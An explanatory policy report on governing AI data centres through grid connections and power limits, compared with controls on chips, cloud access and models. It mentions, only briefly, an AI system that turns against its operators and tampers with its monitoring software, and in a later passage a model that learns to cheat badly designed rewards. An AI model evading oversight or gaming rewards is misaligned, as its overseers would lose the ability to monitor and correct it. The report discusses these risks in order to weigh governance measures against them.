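# Energy governance of AI data centres, alongside the governance of chips, cloud access and models

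## What electricity, chips, cloud access and models each let a government control

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest draw as much power as a city, day and night. Governments controlled electricity long before anyone trained an AI model. Public bodies decide who may connect to the grid, what customers pay, and whose supply to reduce first in a shortage. Energy governance is the use of these powers over AI data centres. There are also three newer kinds of control. Compute governance covers who makes the chips, who may export them, where they are and how their owners use them. Cloud governance covers companies that rent out computing power remotely, including what they must check and report about their customers. Model governance covers the training, testing, release and operation of the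 models.

Each kind of governance works at its own points of control, the places in the supply chain where an authority can observe an activity, attach conditions to it or stop it. A utility can switch off a data centre without knowing what its computers are doing, while a regulator of models may know a great deal about a model but have no way to stop the computers. This section first covers how much electricity is at stake, then follows one model from the power station to its users to show these differences.

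### How much electricity, and what limits it

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (485,000 gigawatt-hours, or GWh). *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the IEA, projects that they will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of world electricity demand, and that consumption at AI-focused sites will triple between 2025 and 2030. The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, puts the 2030 figure at about 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026).

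A small number of sites account for much of the planned growth. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports the IEA's count of 93 large "AI factories", data centres built specifically for AI, with a combined projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Running at full power for a year, they would use about 440 terawatt-hours, most of the increase the agency expects between 2025 and 2030. Real sites rarely draw their full rated power, and the IEA does not expect every project to go ahead. Still, with fewer than a hundred sites, a government could know each one individually, which it could never do with the users of AI.

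Several shortages are limiting the growth of AI data centres at once. A timeline in the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines, along with memory and advanced packaging, the step in chip production that joins processors and memory. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. The summary of Morales's article identifies power grids, rather than chips, as the real bottleneck, which goes further than the IEA's list. This mix of shortages matters for governance because conditions are most effective when attached to something scarce; a developer who could get a second grid connection next month, for example, would have little reason to accept conditions on the first.

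Grid connections are scarce for now. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stalled in connection queues worldwide, including wind, solar and storage as well as data centres and other large consumers. It also estimates that better use of existing lines and more flexible connection terms could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term. Much of the scarcity therefore results from rules, which regulators can change faster than utilities can build lines.

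### From the power station to the building

A developer that wants to train one large model on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at a new site in northern Virginia will need about 130 megawatts (MW) of power, roughly the average use of 100,000 American homes.

State authorities decide whether and where a power plant may be built, and a nuclear plant also needs a federal licence. These officials learn nothing about the AI model the electricity will power. They also cannot easily use their authority over a plant to control the model, because electricity from many plants mixes in a shared network. A data-centre owner's contract with a wind farm sets payments but does not direct the wind farm's electricity to particular chips. An order to shut one power station would affect every customer of the network, unless the station is beside the data centre and supplies it directly, an arrangement known as co-location.

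The grid connection gives a government much stronger control. The developer applies to the local utility for service at 130 MW, and the request joins a queue. Engineers study whether the new demand would overload lines or transformers, or leave the region short of power at its peak. They then list the upgrades needed and the price. The developer signs an agreement and posts security, the utility builds a substation and perhaps a new line, and the site receives power in stages as its halls fill with servers. This process of study, approval and construction is called interconnection. Any authority that can delay a step or set terms for it has control over the project before any chips arrive.

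The developer's electricity service can be firm or interruptible (also called non-firm). With firm supply, the utility plans to serve the full 130 MW at every hour, including the hottest afternoon of the year. With interruptible supply, the customer agrees to curtailment, which means its power use can be reduced or cut off entirely under stated conditions. In exchange, it may pay less or connect sooner. The IEA recommends that grid operators explore non-firm connections and speed up the connection process for data centres that cut demand on request.

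Most data centres have batteries and generators in case grid power fails. The batteries supply power for the seconds or minutes that the diesel or gas generators need to start, and the generators can run for as long as their fuel lasts and air-quality permits allow. Disconnecting the Virginia site from the grid would therefore not stop its chips at once.

A developer can also generate power on site for everyday use. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site gas supply needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand, so a data centre drawing 130 MW would need a plant of roughly 170 to 220 MW. Gas turbines are in short supply, and developers still prefer grid power for most data centres.

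In the United States, four kinds of body share authority over a data centre's grid connection. The utility signs the service contract, reads the meter and can physically cut off the power. In much of the country, a regional grid operator runs the high-voltage network and the wholesale market for many utilities. Northern Virginia's operator is PJM Interconnection, which covers all or part of thirteen states. The state commission regulates the utility's retail rates and terms, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales. Local governments also have a say through zoning. Most of Texas has its own grid, which is largely outside FERC's authority.

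The division of authority between federal and state governments has become central to the debate over data centres. In October 2025 the US Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider rules on connecting large loads, which FERC described as demand generally above 20 MW. Many state and utility rules set a higher threshold, often 75 MW. As the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* notes, FERC had never before asserted jurisdiction over the connection of retail customers, which states have historically regulated.

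The commission took a narrower route. On 18 June 2026 it issued orders to the six regional grid operators under its authority, giving each of them 60 days to justify its existing rules or propose new ones. Gulstone, Forshay and colleagues (2026), in *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework for Large Loads and Co-Located Generation*, list the subjects that the operators had to address:

- how they study requests for transmission service;
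- how they keep the cost of upgrades from shifting to other customers;
- how they treat co-located plants and generation on the customer's side of the meter;
- what new service they offer to loads that can flex;
- how they study power plants that serve a large load nearby.

Troutman Energy Report's *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions* (2026) describes how authority is split between the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the states. FERC claimed exclusive jurisdiction over interstate transmission service on behalf of large loads, such as data centres, including the studies that determine which network upgrades they need. States keep control over the terms of retail sales, who may sell power to retail customers, and where a project may be built. FERC added that the orders do not intrude on state authority over the siting and permitting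 of power plants.

PJM proposed to curtail large loads that did not come with matching new generation. On 9 October 2026 FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that the curtailment part intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). In November PJM proposed a different reform, under which it would study requests from large loads and power plants in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

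Federal law limits how far AI can be governed through the grid, because it requires transmission terms to be just and reasonable, and free of undue discrimination. A grid operator can treat a 130 MW customer differently because its demand strains the network. AI clusters give operators plenty of such grounds, since the IEA reports that their demand repeatedly swings by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. It would be much harder to defend a rule that gave an AI cluster worse terms than a steel mill with the same load pattern because of what its computers were calculating. Legislators could change the standard. Under current law, however, electricity regulators have authority over load, which can be the same for a dangerous model as for a harmless one.

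### Chips and the cloud contract

Those who supply a data centre's chips have control over what goes inside it, and the main instrument is US export control. Since October 2022 the Department of Commerce has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. Performance thresholds define which chips are restricted, and the H100 is one of them. Related controls cover the machines that make such chips. The controls remain in force in late 2026 and work best at the border. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that they assume, but do not provide, ways to check who uses a chip after its sale, to notice diversion through third countries, and to keep a restricted buyer from renting the same chips remotely.

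Chips nevertheless have advantages over power as a means of control. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, compare tracking chips with searching for data centres and favour tracking chips. Few companies make them, so an inspector can start counting at the factory. Chips are also closer to the activity that a government wants to regulate. A hidden data centre may be hard to find, and developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites. Power metering has the same weakness, because a meter measures consumption at one site and does not show which other sites are working on the same model.

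Future chips might report their own activity. The H100 already has internal counters for its operations, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against someone determined to cheat, because they were built for debugging and can be accessed through the chip's firmware. Tamper-resistant meters built for this purpose would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to become common enough to matter.

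Many developers rent their chips, which makes the cloud contract a point of control. The provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer holds, for how many hours, how they are wired together and how much power they draw. Ansari rates the collection of these records as deployable now, since providers already keep them for billing. Software can use such data to attempt workload classification, which means working out from the outside whether chips are training a model, running one or doing something else. In cooperative settings, classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically measured how they perform when a customer disguises its work.

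A customer turned away by one cloud provider can get around identity checks by splitting its order among several others. The checks also miss a developer that owns its data centre, because it has no provider to report it.

Cloud rules have been the least stable of the four kinds. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for reports on clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second with fast internal networking. The Virginia cluster, with 100,000 chips each performing roughly 10^15 operations per second, would be almost exactly at that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The main American cloud rule in late 2026 covers remote access and has been in effect since November. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

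### From megawatts to a training run

Training is the stage at which the developer feeds data through the model and adjusts its internal values, called weights, until it performs well. The usual measure of a run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums that the chips carry out. Electricity and computation are linked by a short formula:

**Training FLOP = (P ÷ overhead) × t × e × U**

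P is the whole site's power draw in watts, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Overhead is the ratio of the site's total power to the power that reaches its computers, so dividing by it deducts cooling and electrical losses. The term e is the number of operations the computers could do per joule at full speed (a joule is one watt for one second). U is utilisation, the share of that full speed the run achieves. For a large run, 40% is a reasonable figure, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

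For the Virginia site, P is 130 million watts. With an assumed overhead of 1.1, about 118 million watts reach the computers, or 1,180 watts for each H100. The chip is rated at 700 watts, and the rest goes to processors, memory, networking and fans. Dividing the H100's full speed of 10^15 operations per second by 1,180 watts gives about 8.5 × 10^11 operations per joule. Multiplying this by 40% utilisation and by 118 million watts gives 4 × 10^19 operations per second for the cluster. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, and uses 90 GWh at 130 MW.

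The same site could hold newer hardware. Each chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems, from the generation after the H100, performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and needs around 2,000 watts with everything included.

| The same 130 MW site | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it can power | 100,000 | 65,000 |
| Full speed per chip (operations per second) | 1.0 × 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Cluster speed at 40% utilisation | 4.0 × 10^19 | 6.5 × 10^19 |
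| Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 18 days |
| Electricity for the run | 90 GWh | 56 GWh |

The basic difficulty with a fixed limit in megawatts is that it allows more computation as chips become more efficient. If performance per watt rises by a factor of 1.6 a year, a site gets 1.6 times as much computation from the same power after one year, 2.6 times after two and 4.1 times after three. After the first year, it can finish the same run in about three-fifths of the time with no change to its grid connection. A 130 MW limit that allowed 10^26 FLOP a month when a regulator wrote it would allow about 4 × 10^26 three years later. To hold computation steady, the regulator would have to lower the limit by three-eighths every year, to about 32 MW by the end of the third.

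The rate of 1.6 times a year is an assumption. The newer chip in the table performs 1.6 times as many operations per joule as the older one, but they reached the market roughly two years apart, so the yearly gain was smaller. However, the table counts 16-bit arithmetic for both chips. Each works about twice as fast on less precise 8-bit numbers, so a developer that moves from 16-bit arithmetic on the older chip to 8-bit arithmetic on the newer one gets more than three times the operations per joule. Even at a more cautious rate of 1.3 times a year, a fixed limit would loosen by a factor of 2.2 in three years.

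A limit on power can still restrain developers even as better chips loosen it. Ansari cites an estimate that the computation used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, it would grow 64-fold in three more years, but better chips on a fixed power supply would provide only about a fourfold increase. The remaining factor of 16 would have to come from more power or longer training runs. Power limits do not restrict improvements in software, though, and these are rapid. The IEA finds that hardware and software improvements together have recently cut the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold a year.

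Developers can also get round a megawatt limit. It caps the speed of computation but not the total, so a developer willing to wait three months instead of one can train a model three times as large. A limit in gigawatt-hours would cap the total, but it would also count the electricity that the site uses to serve users. A developer could also divide the training run between sites. Two sites of 65 MW could share the work of the Virginia cluster while each stayed under a 75 MW threshold for large loads. Both would count as large under the 20 MW definition in FERC's docket, so the threshold that grid regulators choose determines how much AI training they would notice.

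A power bill is not enough to work out how much computation a site performed, because it records power and time but not the chip, number format or utilisation. The same 90 GWh that yields 10^26 FLOP on H100s would yield half as much at 20% utilisation and over three times as much on GB200s with 8-bit arithmetic. Ansari notes that power readings alone also cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

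### Release, and the rules on models

When the training run ends, the developer decides whether to keep the model in-house, offer it as a service, or publish its weights for anyone to download. Utilities, grid operators and energy regulators have no part in that decision. Model governance applies at this stage, and its thresholds use FLOP, the unit in the formula above. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

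California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, the size of the run in the worked example. Developers above it have transparency duties, which are most extensive for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law also requires critical safety incidents to be reported to the state within 15 days and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish safety frameworks. It allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither law requires a developer to obtain a licence before training a model or places conditions on its electricity.

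Unlike the others, these rules cover what a model can do and what its developer knows about the danger, but they depend heavily on the developer's word. Ansari notes that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on companies' own figures for training computation, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. Electricity records could provide a rough check for under-reporting. If a developer reported a run of 10^25 FLOP and its site had used 90 GWh on H100s in the same month, with nothing else running, the reported figure would be about ten times too low for ordinary utilisation. An inspector would then have good reason to ask what the rest of the electricity was used for.

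An authority can interrupt a model that a company offers as a service if it controls the chips the model runs on or their electricity. Once the weights are published, anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware, in any country and on any grid. California and New York can still fine the developer for breaching its duties, but neither they nor the utility in Virginia can recall the copies.

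## The arguments for and against using energy to govern AI

A government that wants to influence an AI model before its weights are public needs something it can see and withhold. Chips are the usual choice. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why by naming four properties of computing hardware that the other ingredients of AI mostly lack:

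- **Detectability.** Large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in a big building with heavy power and cooling equipment, which outsiders can find.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can keep other people off it. Data and algorithms, by contrast, spread freely once someone publishes them.
- **Quantifiability.** An inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one works.
- **Supply chain concentration.** One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

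### How electricity compares with chips, cloud access and models

Sastry and colleagues rate computing hardware high on all four properties but do not rate electricity. The table includes their ratings for chips and trained models, and adds assessments of electricity and cloud access on the same four properties.

| Property | Electricity | Chips | Cloud access | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High for a large site, low for what it computes | High | Medium | Low |
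| Excludable | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High for energy, medium for computation | High | High | Low |
| Concentrated supply | Low worldwide, high at any one site | High | High | High |

Chips score highly for detectability partly because a large cluster's power draw helps reveal it. A 130 MW site needs a substation and permits, and the utility learns of it long before the first server arrives. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of more than 100 MW existed in 2023. They also note that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run there, and that most data centres also do work unrelated to AI. A cloud provider knows much more about how its customers use its services, but a government sees that information only if the provider shares it.

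Electricity is a blunt means of exclusion because a utility can refuse or disconnect a whole site but cannot cut off one tenant and leave the others running. A cloud provider can cut off a single customer by closing an account. An electricity meter records energy precisely but, as the Virginia example showed, gives only a rough idea of the computation.

Energy differs from chips most in its supply chain. Anyone with gas, sunlight, a river or uranium can generate electricity, so no country or company can withhold it from the world as the makers of advanced chips could withhold theirs. At any one site, however, the developer usually depends on the single utility that owns the local wires. The developer can choose among many sites before construction starts, but has almost no choice afterwards. Chips can cross a border in a day, while a finished data centre, which may have cost billions of dollars,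 cannot be moved.

States face a timing problem when they use energy to govern AI. If a state announces strict conditions early, developers can build in a neighbouring state instead. If it imposes them after a company has built, the company cannot easily escape them, but other companies will be more hesitant to invest there. Conditions that apply across a country or group of countries avoid some of this problem, which is one reason the division of authority between FERC and the American states matters so much.

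### Energy as a further layer of protection

*The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model, and an Assessment of Current-State AI* (Gao, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) includes energy in its framework of things that AI regulation can act on. The framework takes algorithms, data and computing power from Ben Buchanan's "AI triad" of 2020 and adds two elements, one for energy and one for people and organisations. For each of the five, Gao and colleagues ask whether a country requires registration and disclosure, monitors what happens, and enforces its rules. They reviewed laws up to June 2024 and found that neither the European Union nor China regulated AI's energy use.

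The paper gives two reasons for including energy. Energy use rises with computation, so it can serve as a simple measure of how much AI a company is running. Governments also already approve, restrict or modify energy projects, so they can influence AI without creating new powers. The second reason is more convincing, because energy is only a rough measure of computation, for the reasons above, and the paper does not test how rough.

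Researchers who worry about catastrophic risks have their own reason to look beyond chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that governments should build the capacity to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, and it lists as an open question what levers exist other than computing power and security. Advocates of energy governance have since proposed measures that would cover a data centre from its first application for power through its working life.

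At the 130 MW site in Virginia, energy governance would work roughly as follows. When the developer applied for a connection, it would have to disclose who owned the site, who its main computing customers were, and whether the site would be used to train or run frontier models (the most capable of their time). Auditors would verify the answers. The size of the connection, its place in the queue or the right to firm supply would depend on the result. Once the site was running, the operator would report major changes, such as new chips or customers. In an emergency, an authority could interrupt the supply under rules agreed in advance. Similar duties would apply to on-site generation, so that a developer could not avoid them by buying its own turbines.

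Under this plan, a separate authority for AI safety or cybersecurity would judge the AI models, so grid engineers would not have to. The utility would act on the authority's certificate, much as utilities already wait for an electrical inspector's approval before they switch on a new building. Asking what a customer's computers are for also has a precedent. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's government-owned utility, has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining that starts at 50 kilowatts, and a customer who declares some other use but turns out to be mining can face different connection costs. However, mining is much easier to define than frontier AI, and a single data centre may switch between training, running models and ordinary cloud work in the same afternoon.

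Supporters of energy rules don't expect them to be enough on their own. They argue that different controls fail for different reasons, so several imperfect ones together can catch more than the best one alone. Suppose that chip controls miss 30% of secret AI projects and grid checks miss 50%. If the failures are unrelated, only 15% of projects escape both. But if every project that can smuggle chips can also generate its own power, 30% still escape and the grid checks add nothing. A hostile government's project could probably do both. Grid checks therefore help most against ordinary companies that cut corners and least against the best-equipped evaders.

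Advocates also argue that controlling energy could help contain an AI system that acts against its operators. Such a system might tamper with the software that monitors it, but it would still need electricity, cooling and people willing to restart machines. It also could not fully control a breaker that a person has to operate by hand.

### Leaving energy regulators to cost and reliability

The opposing view is that energy regulators already have a difficult job and should stick to it. Their job is to keep the supply reliable and to stop one group of customers from paying another's costs. Data centres make both tasks harder, and a commission that also had to consider AI risks such as pandemics and cyberattacks would do its main work worse. In the United States, the law is also an obstacle, as described earlier, because a grid operator needs a grid-related reason to treat one customer worse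 than another.

Expertise is another difficulty. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. Economists and power engineers would understand them much less. Ball also notes that developers update their models almost every week, whereas a utility connects a data centre once, for decades. A safety certificate issued at connection would cover models that the developer would soon replace or had not yet built.

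Cutting the power could also harm uninvolved people if a hospital or a bank uses the same data centre. A government that can disconnect computers because of what they compute could use that ability against a newspaper or a political opponent.

The proposal for a separate AI authority answers the objection about skill well, and could partly answer the one about timing if the certificate had to be renewed. It doesn't answer the objection about the mandate, because legislators would have to pass a new law, and they could use that law to put the duty directly on AI developers without involving the grid. Ball's preferred system doesn't involve the grid either. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify companies that chose to take part, and those companies would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Taking part would be much less voluntary if a grid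 connection depended on the certificate.

Using the grid would add a stronger incentive to comply. New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, a developer with 100,000 of them waiting for power loses $4.8 million a day. This is a good argument for using the grid to enforce rules that somebody else has written, but a much weaker one for letting energy regulators write them.

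### Building more power, faster

Many people in industry and government think the real problem with AI's electricity is that there is too little of it. Gao and colleagues collect such statements from the heads of AI companies. Elon Musk predicted that after chips and transformers, "the next shortage will be electricity". Mark Zuckerberg called energy the main bottleneck for new AI data centres, and Sam Altman said AI's future would require breakthroughs in energy technology.

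The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contrasts American energy capacity, which it describes as stagnant since the 1970s, with China's rapid expansion of its grid. It calls for keeping existing power plants open, getting more out of existing transmission lines and connecting new reliable sources quickly. In October 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to aim for 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, pointing out that China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States 51.

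The case for expansion rests on more than company profits. If AI brings better medicine and faster growth, each year spent waiting for a substation delays those benefits. If China leads in AI, the United States will have less say in how the world uses it. Expansion could also help governance, because a company that goes abroad for electricity may no longer be subject to American rules on models and cloud access, and a country can regulate more when the data centres are on its own soil.

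OpenAI's comparison is less dramatic than it looks, because most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their rated output. OpenAI would also be a major buyer of the power it wants others to help build. Still, its basic point about delay is sound, and the IEA's figures on connection queues support it.

Expansion and energy governance do not have to conflict. A government that supplies land or a fast connection can ask for something in return, but its bargaining power lasts only as long as connections are scarce. Anyone who wants both abundant power and conditions on its use would have to secure the conditions before power becomes abundant, or put them in a law that applies whether or not power is scarce.

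### If better algorithms replace computation

The arguments so far depend on capable AI needing a great deal of computation. If better algorithms let developers get the same results with less, chips and electricity both become weaker means of control.

The best recent evidence for this comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. A Chinese account of the post, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), also reports a prediction that, as research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Since June,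 Anthropic has been asking for the legal threshold to be lowered to 10^25 FLOP.

A large training run may draw too little power to fall under energy rules, which weakens the case for energy governance. With the GB200 chips described earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 56 GWh. Spread over three months, that is about 26 MW, well below the 75 MW at which many grid rules for large loads begin. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need less than 3 MW over the same period.

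The power needed to reach a given level of capability also keeps falling. In 2025, Ball estimated that algorithms were improving by about 400% a year. If we cautiously treat that as a fourfold gain and assume, as before, that chips do 1.6 times as much per watt each year, the electricity needed falls by a factor of 6.4 a year. A model that takes a month to train at 130 MW today would take a month at about 20 MW next year, 3 MW the year after and 0.5 MW the year after that, which would be too little for any large-load rule to cover.

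backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on checking computing power. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov argued that it depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. Anthropic's statement covers most of its released models, so the strongest could have used more. Nesov guessed that one of them, Fable 5, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are three times as efficient. Matching it would then still take 10^26. The figures are guesses, but the reasoning is right: what matters is how much the most dangerous models need, and Anthropic's statement leaves that open.

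Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic lists the allocation of computing power as one of three things the public should be able to track.

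How much would a limit on research computing slow progress? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

**Rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45**

Labour here includes work by both people and AI systems. If labour and computing both quadruple, progress becomes four times as fast, but if only labour quadruples, it becomes only 2.1 times as fast. The evaluation organisation METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that faster researchers would have given the company a reason to buy more computing for experiments, and that counting this brings AI's share below half. The model's exponents are assumptions, so its exact results deserve little weight. But if it is even roughly right, better algorithms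 depend partly on computation, and limiting computation would slow algorithmic progress without stopping it.

Some algorithms also bring large gains only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. A developer without much electricity would gain little from copying it. Davidson still expects this dependence on scale to do little to slow a runaway process in which AI systems improve their own software without new hardware.

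The importance of experiments in AI development gives some support to energy governance. A legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP applies to one model's training and misses the thousands of smaller runs the developer used to learn how to train it. A limit on a company's total power would cover them all. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan fears that limits on pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. A power limit would avoid this problem because both stages use electricity, so the limit would give developers no reason to prefer one to the other.

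Running a model for millions of people also takes a lot of power, even if the model was cheap to train. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that running models made up 90% of its AI workload. Limits on electricity or chips can therefore slow a new model's spread through the economy. They offer little protection against someone who needs only one copy, for example to design a pathogen, because a single copy can run on a few dozen chips or fewer.

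## Texas: connection rules for large data centres and the 2026 pause on approvals

Texas is freer than most American states to set its own terms for data centres, because most of the state has a separate grid that lies largely outside FERC's authority. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), a nonprofit, operates that grid under the supervision of the Public Utility Commission of Texas. In 2025 the state passed a detailed law on connecting very large customers. In August 2026, before the commission had finished the main connection rules under that law, the governor stopped all new data-centre approvals.

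### What Senate Bill 6 requires

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 103 votes to 25. It requires the commission to write connection standards that support business and keep the grid reliable. The standards must also limit stranded costs, which arise when a utility builds lines and substations for a customer who never connects.

The standards apply when a new or expanded connection would bring the total load at one site above 75 MW. The commission may set a lower threshold only if those same aims require it. Legislators based the threshold on a site's effect on transmission, so, as shown earlier, even a large training run can fall below it.

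An applicant above the threshold must:

- disclose whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that, if approved, would lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one;
- pay at least $100,000 for the first transmission study, and more if it later asks for extra capacity;
- show that it controls the site, for example by owning or leasing it;
- make a financial commitment towards the new transmission it needs, such as security at a set price per megawatt;
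- describe any backup generators that could supply at least half of the site's demand.

The developer must also contribute to the utility's costs of connecting the project. Most of these requirements test whether a project is serious. The law firm Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* calls them "gating requirements" that help ERCOT judge which loads are likely to be built. The requirement to disclose similar requests has a gap because it covers only Texas. A developer that has asked for 500 MW in Texas, Ohio and Virginia, but intends to build only once, does not have to disclose the requests in Ohio and Virginia.

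The law's other main subject is electricity shortages. In the worst emergencies, utilities cut off some customers to keep the grid from failing, which engineers call firm load shed. According to a committee analysis of the bill published by the Texas Legislature, large loads should share these cuts so that they fall less heavily on households. Senate Bill 6 provides for three ways to reduce a large customer's demand.

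| What happens | Which customers | When |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT has the utility order the customer to run its backup generators or cut its use | Those under the new connection standards with enough backup generation | After ERCOT has used the market services available to it, apart from those that stabilise the grid's frequency |
| The utility curtails the site, using equipment installed before connection | Customers served at transmission voltage and connected after 31 December 2025, except critical industrial and gas facilities | During firm load shed |
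| ERCOT pays the customer to cut its use until the emergency ends | Customers of at least 75 MW that offer reductions in a competitive process | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice |

A data centre with enough generators can obey an order to switch to backup power without slowing any of its chips. The curtailment equipment could be more useful for controlling AI, because it gives the utility a working procedure for reducing each new site's load. However, the law provides for its use only in a power shortage, so an official who wanted to use it against a dangerous model would need separate legal authority.

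The exemption for critical industrial and gas facilities is a useful precedent for considering what a customer does with its electricity. Legislators had a grid-related reason to do so, because cutting power to a gas facility could leave power stations without fuel. They gave the commission no comparable reason to ask what a data centre computes.

Senate Bill 6 also covers new large loads that share a site with an existing power plant. ERCOT has 120 days to study the arrangement once it has the information it needs, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or set conditions. If the commission misses the deadline, the arrangement goes ahead. Wilden (2026) reports in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* that in July 2026 Texas approved an AI data centre beside a wind farm on condition that it cut its demand rapidly in grid emergencies.

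### The commission's softer rules

The legislature left many details to the commission, including the size of the financial commitments. In March 2026, the commission's chair, Thomas Gleeson, proposed lower fees than those in an earlier draft, according to E&E News' *Texas floats plan to ease data center approvals*. The final version, adopted on 18 September, eased the requirements further by dropping a non-refundable connection fee and giving developers more time to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

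The abandoned fee was $50,000 per megawatt, according to Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026). The developer of a 130 MW site like the one in the Virginia example would have paid $6.5 million, and the developer of a 1,000 MW site $50 million. Under the final rule, each pays a flat $100,000 to begin the study. By dropping the fee, the commission gave up a charge that would have fallen hardest on speculators. A $6.5 million fee is minor for a company about to spend billions on a data centre, but it could end the project of someone who holds an option on land and hopes to sell a place in the queue. The rule still requires site control and financial security, but developers can get the security back.

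A customer can also fall up to 24 months behind its schedule before the utility must tell ERCOT that the capacity is unused. The utility then deducts any unpaid bills from the customer's security and returns the rest. AI developers have a particular reason to wait, because newer chips will do more computation on the same connection.

The softer rules are defensible. Senate Bill 6 directs the commission to support business development, and construction often runs late for reasons developers can't control, such as shortages of transformers and turbines. A developer who stood to lose $50 million might choose another state. But cheap reservations could fill the queue with projects that aren't ready, delaying developers who are ready to build.

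### Why 474 gigawatts of requests overstates real projects

ERCOT's queue of large customers had been growing rapidly. The demand under study rose from just under 72 gigawatts to more than 200 in 11 months, according to *Large Load Update* (Henry, 2026). By June 2026 the queue had reached 438 gigawatts, almost 90% of it for data centres, according to *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026). In early August it stood at about 474 gigawatts.

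The highest demand ERCOT has served is 85,508 MW, in August 2023. The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026) compares this with the 474 gigawatts in the queue and concludes that much of the queue is unlikely to be built in full. The IEA's worldwide figures, given earlier, support this conclusion even more strongly. The IEA expects all the world's data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 108 gigawatts. Data centres account for roughly 427 of the 474 gigawatts in the Texas queue, and a quarter of that capacity running at full power would use about as much electricity as the IEA's worldwide total.

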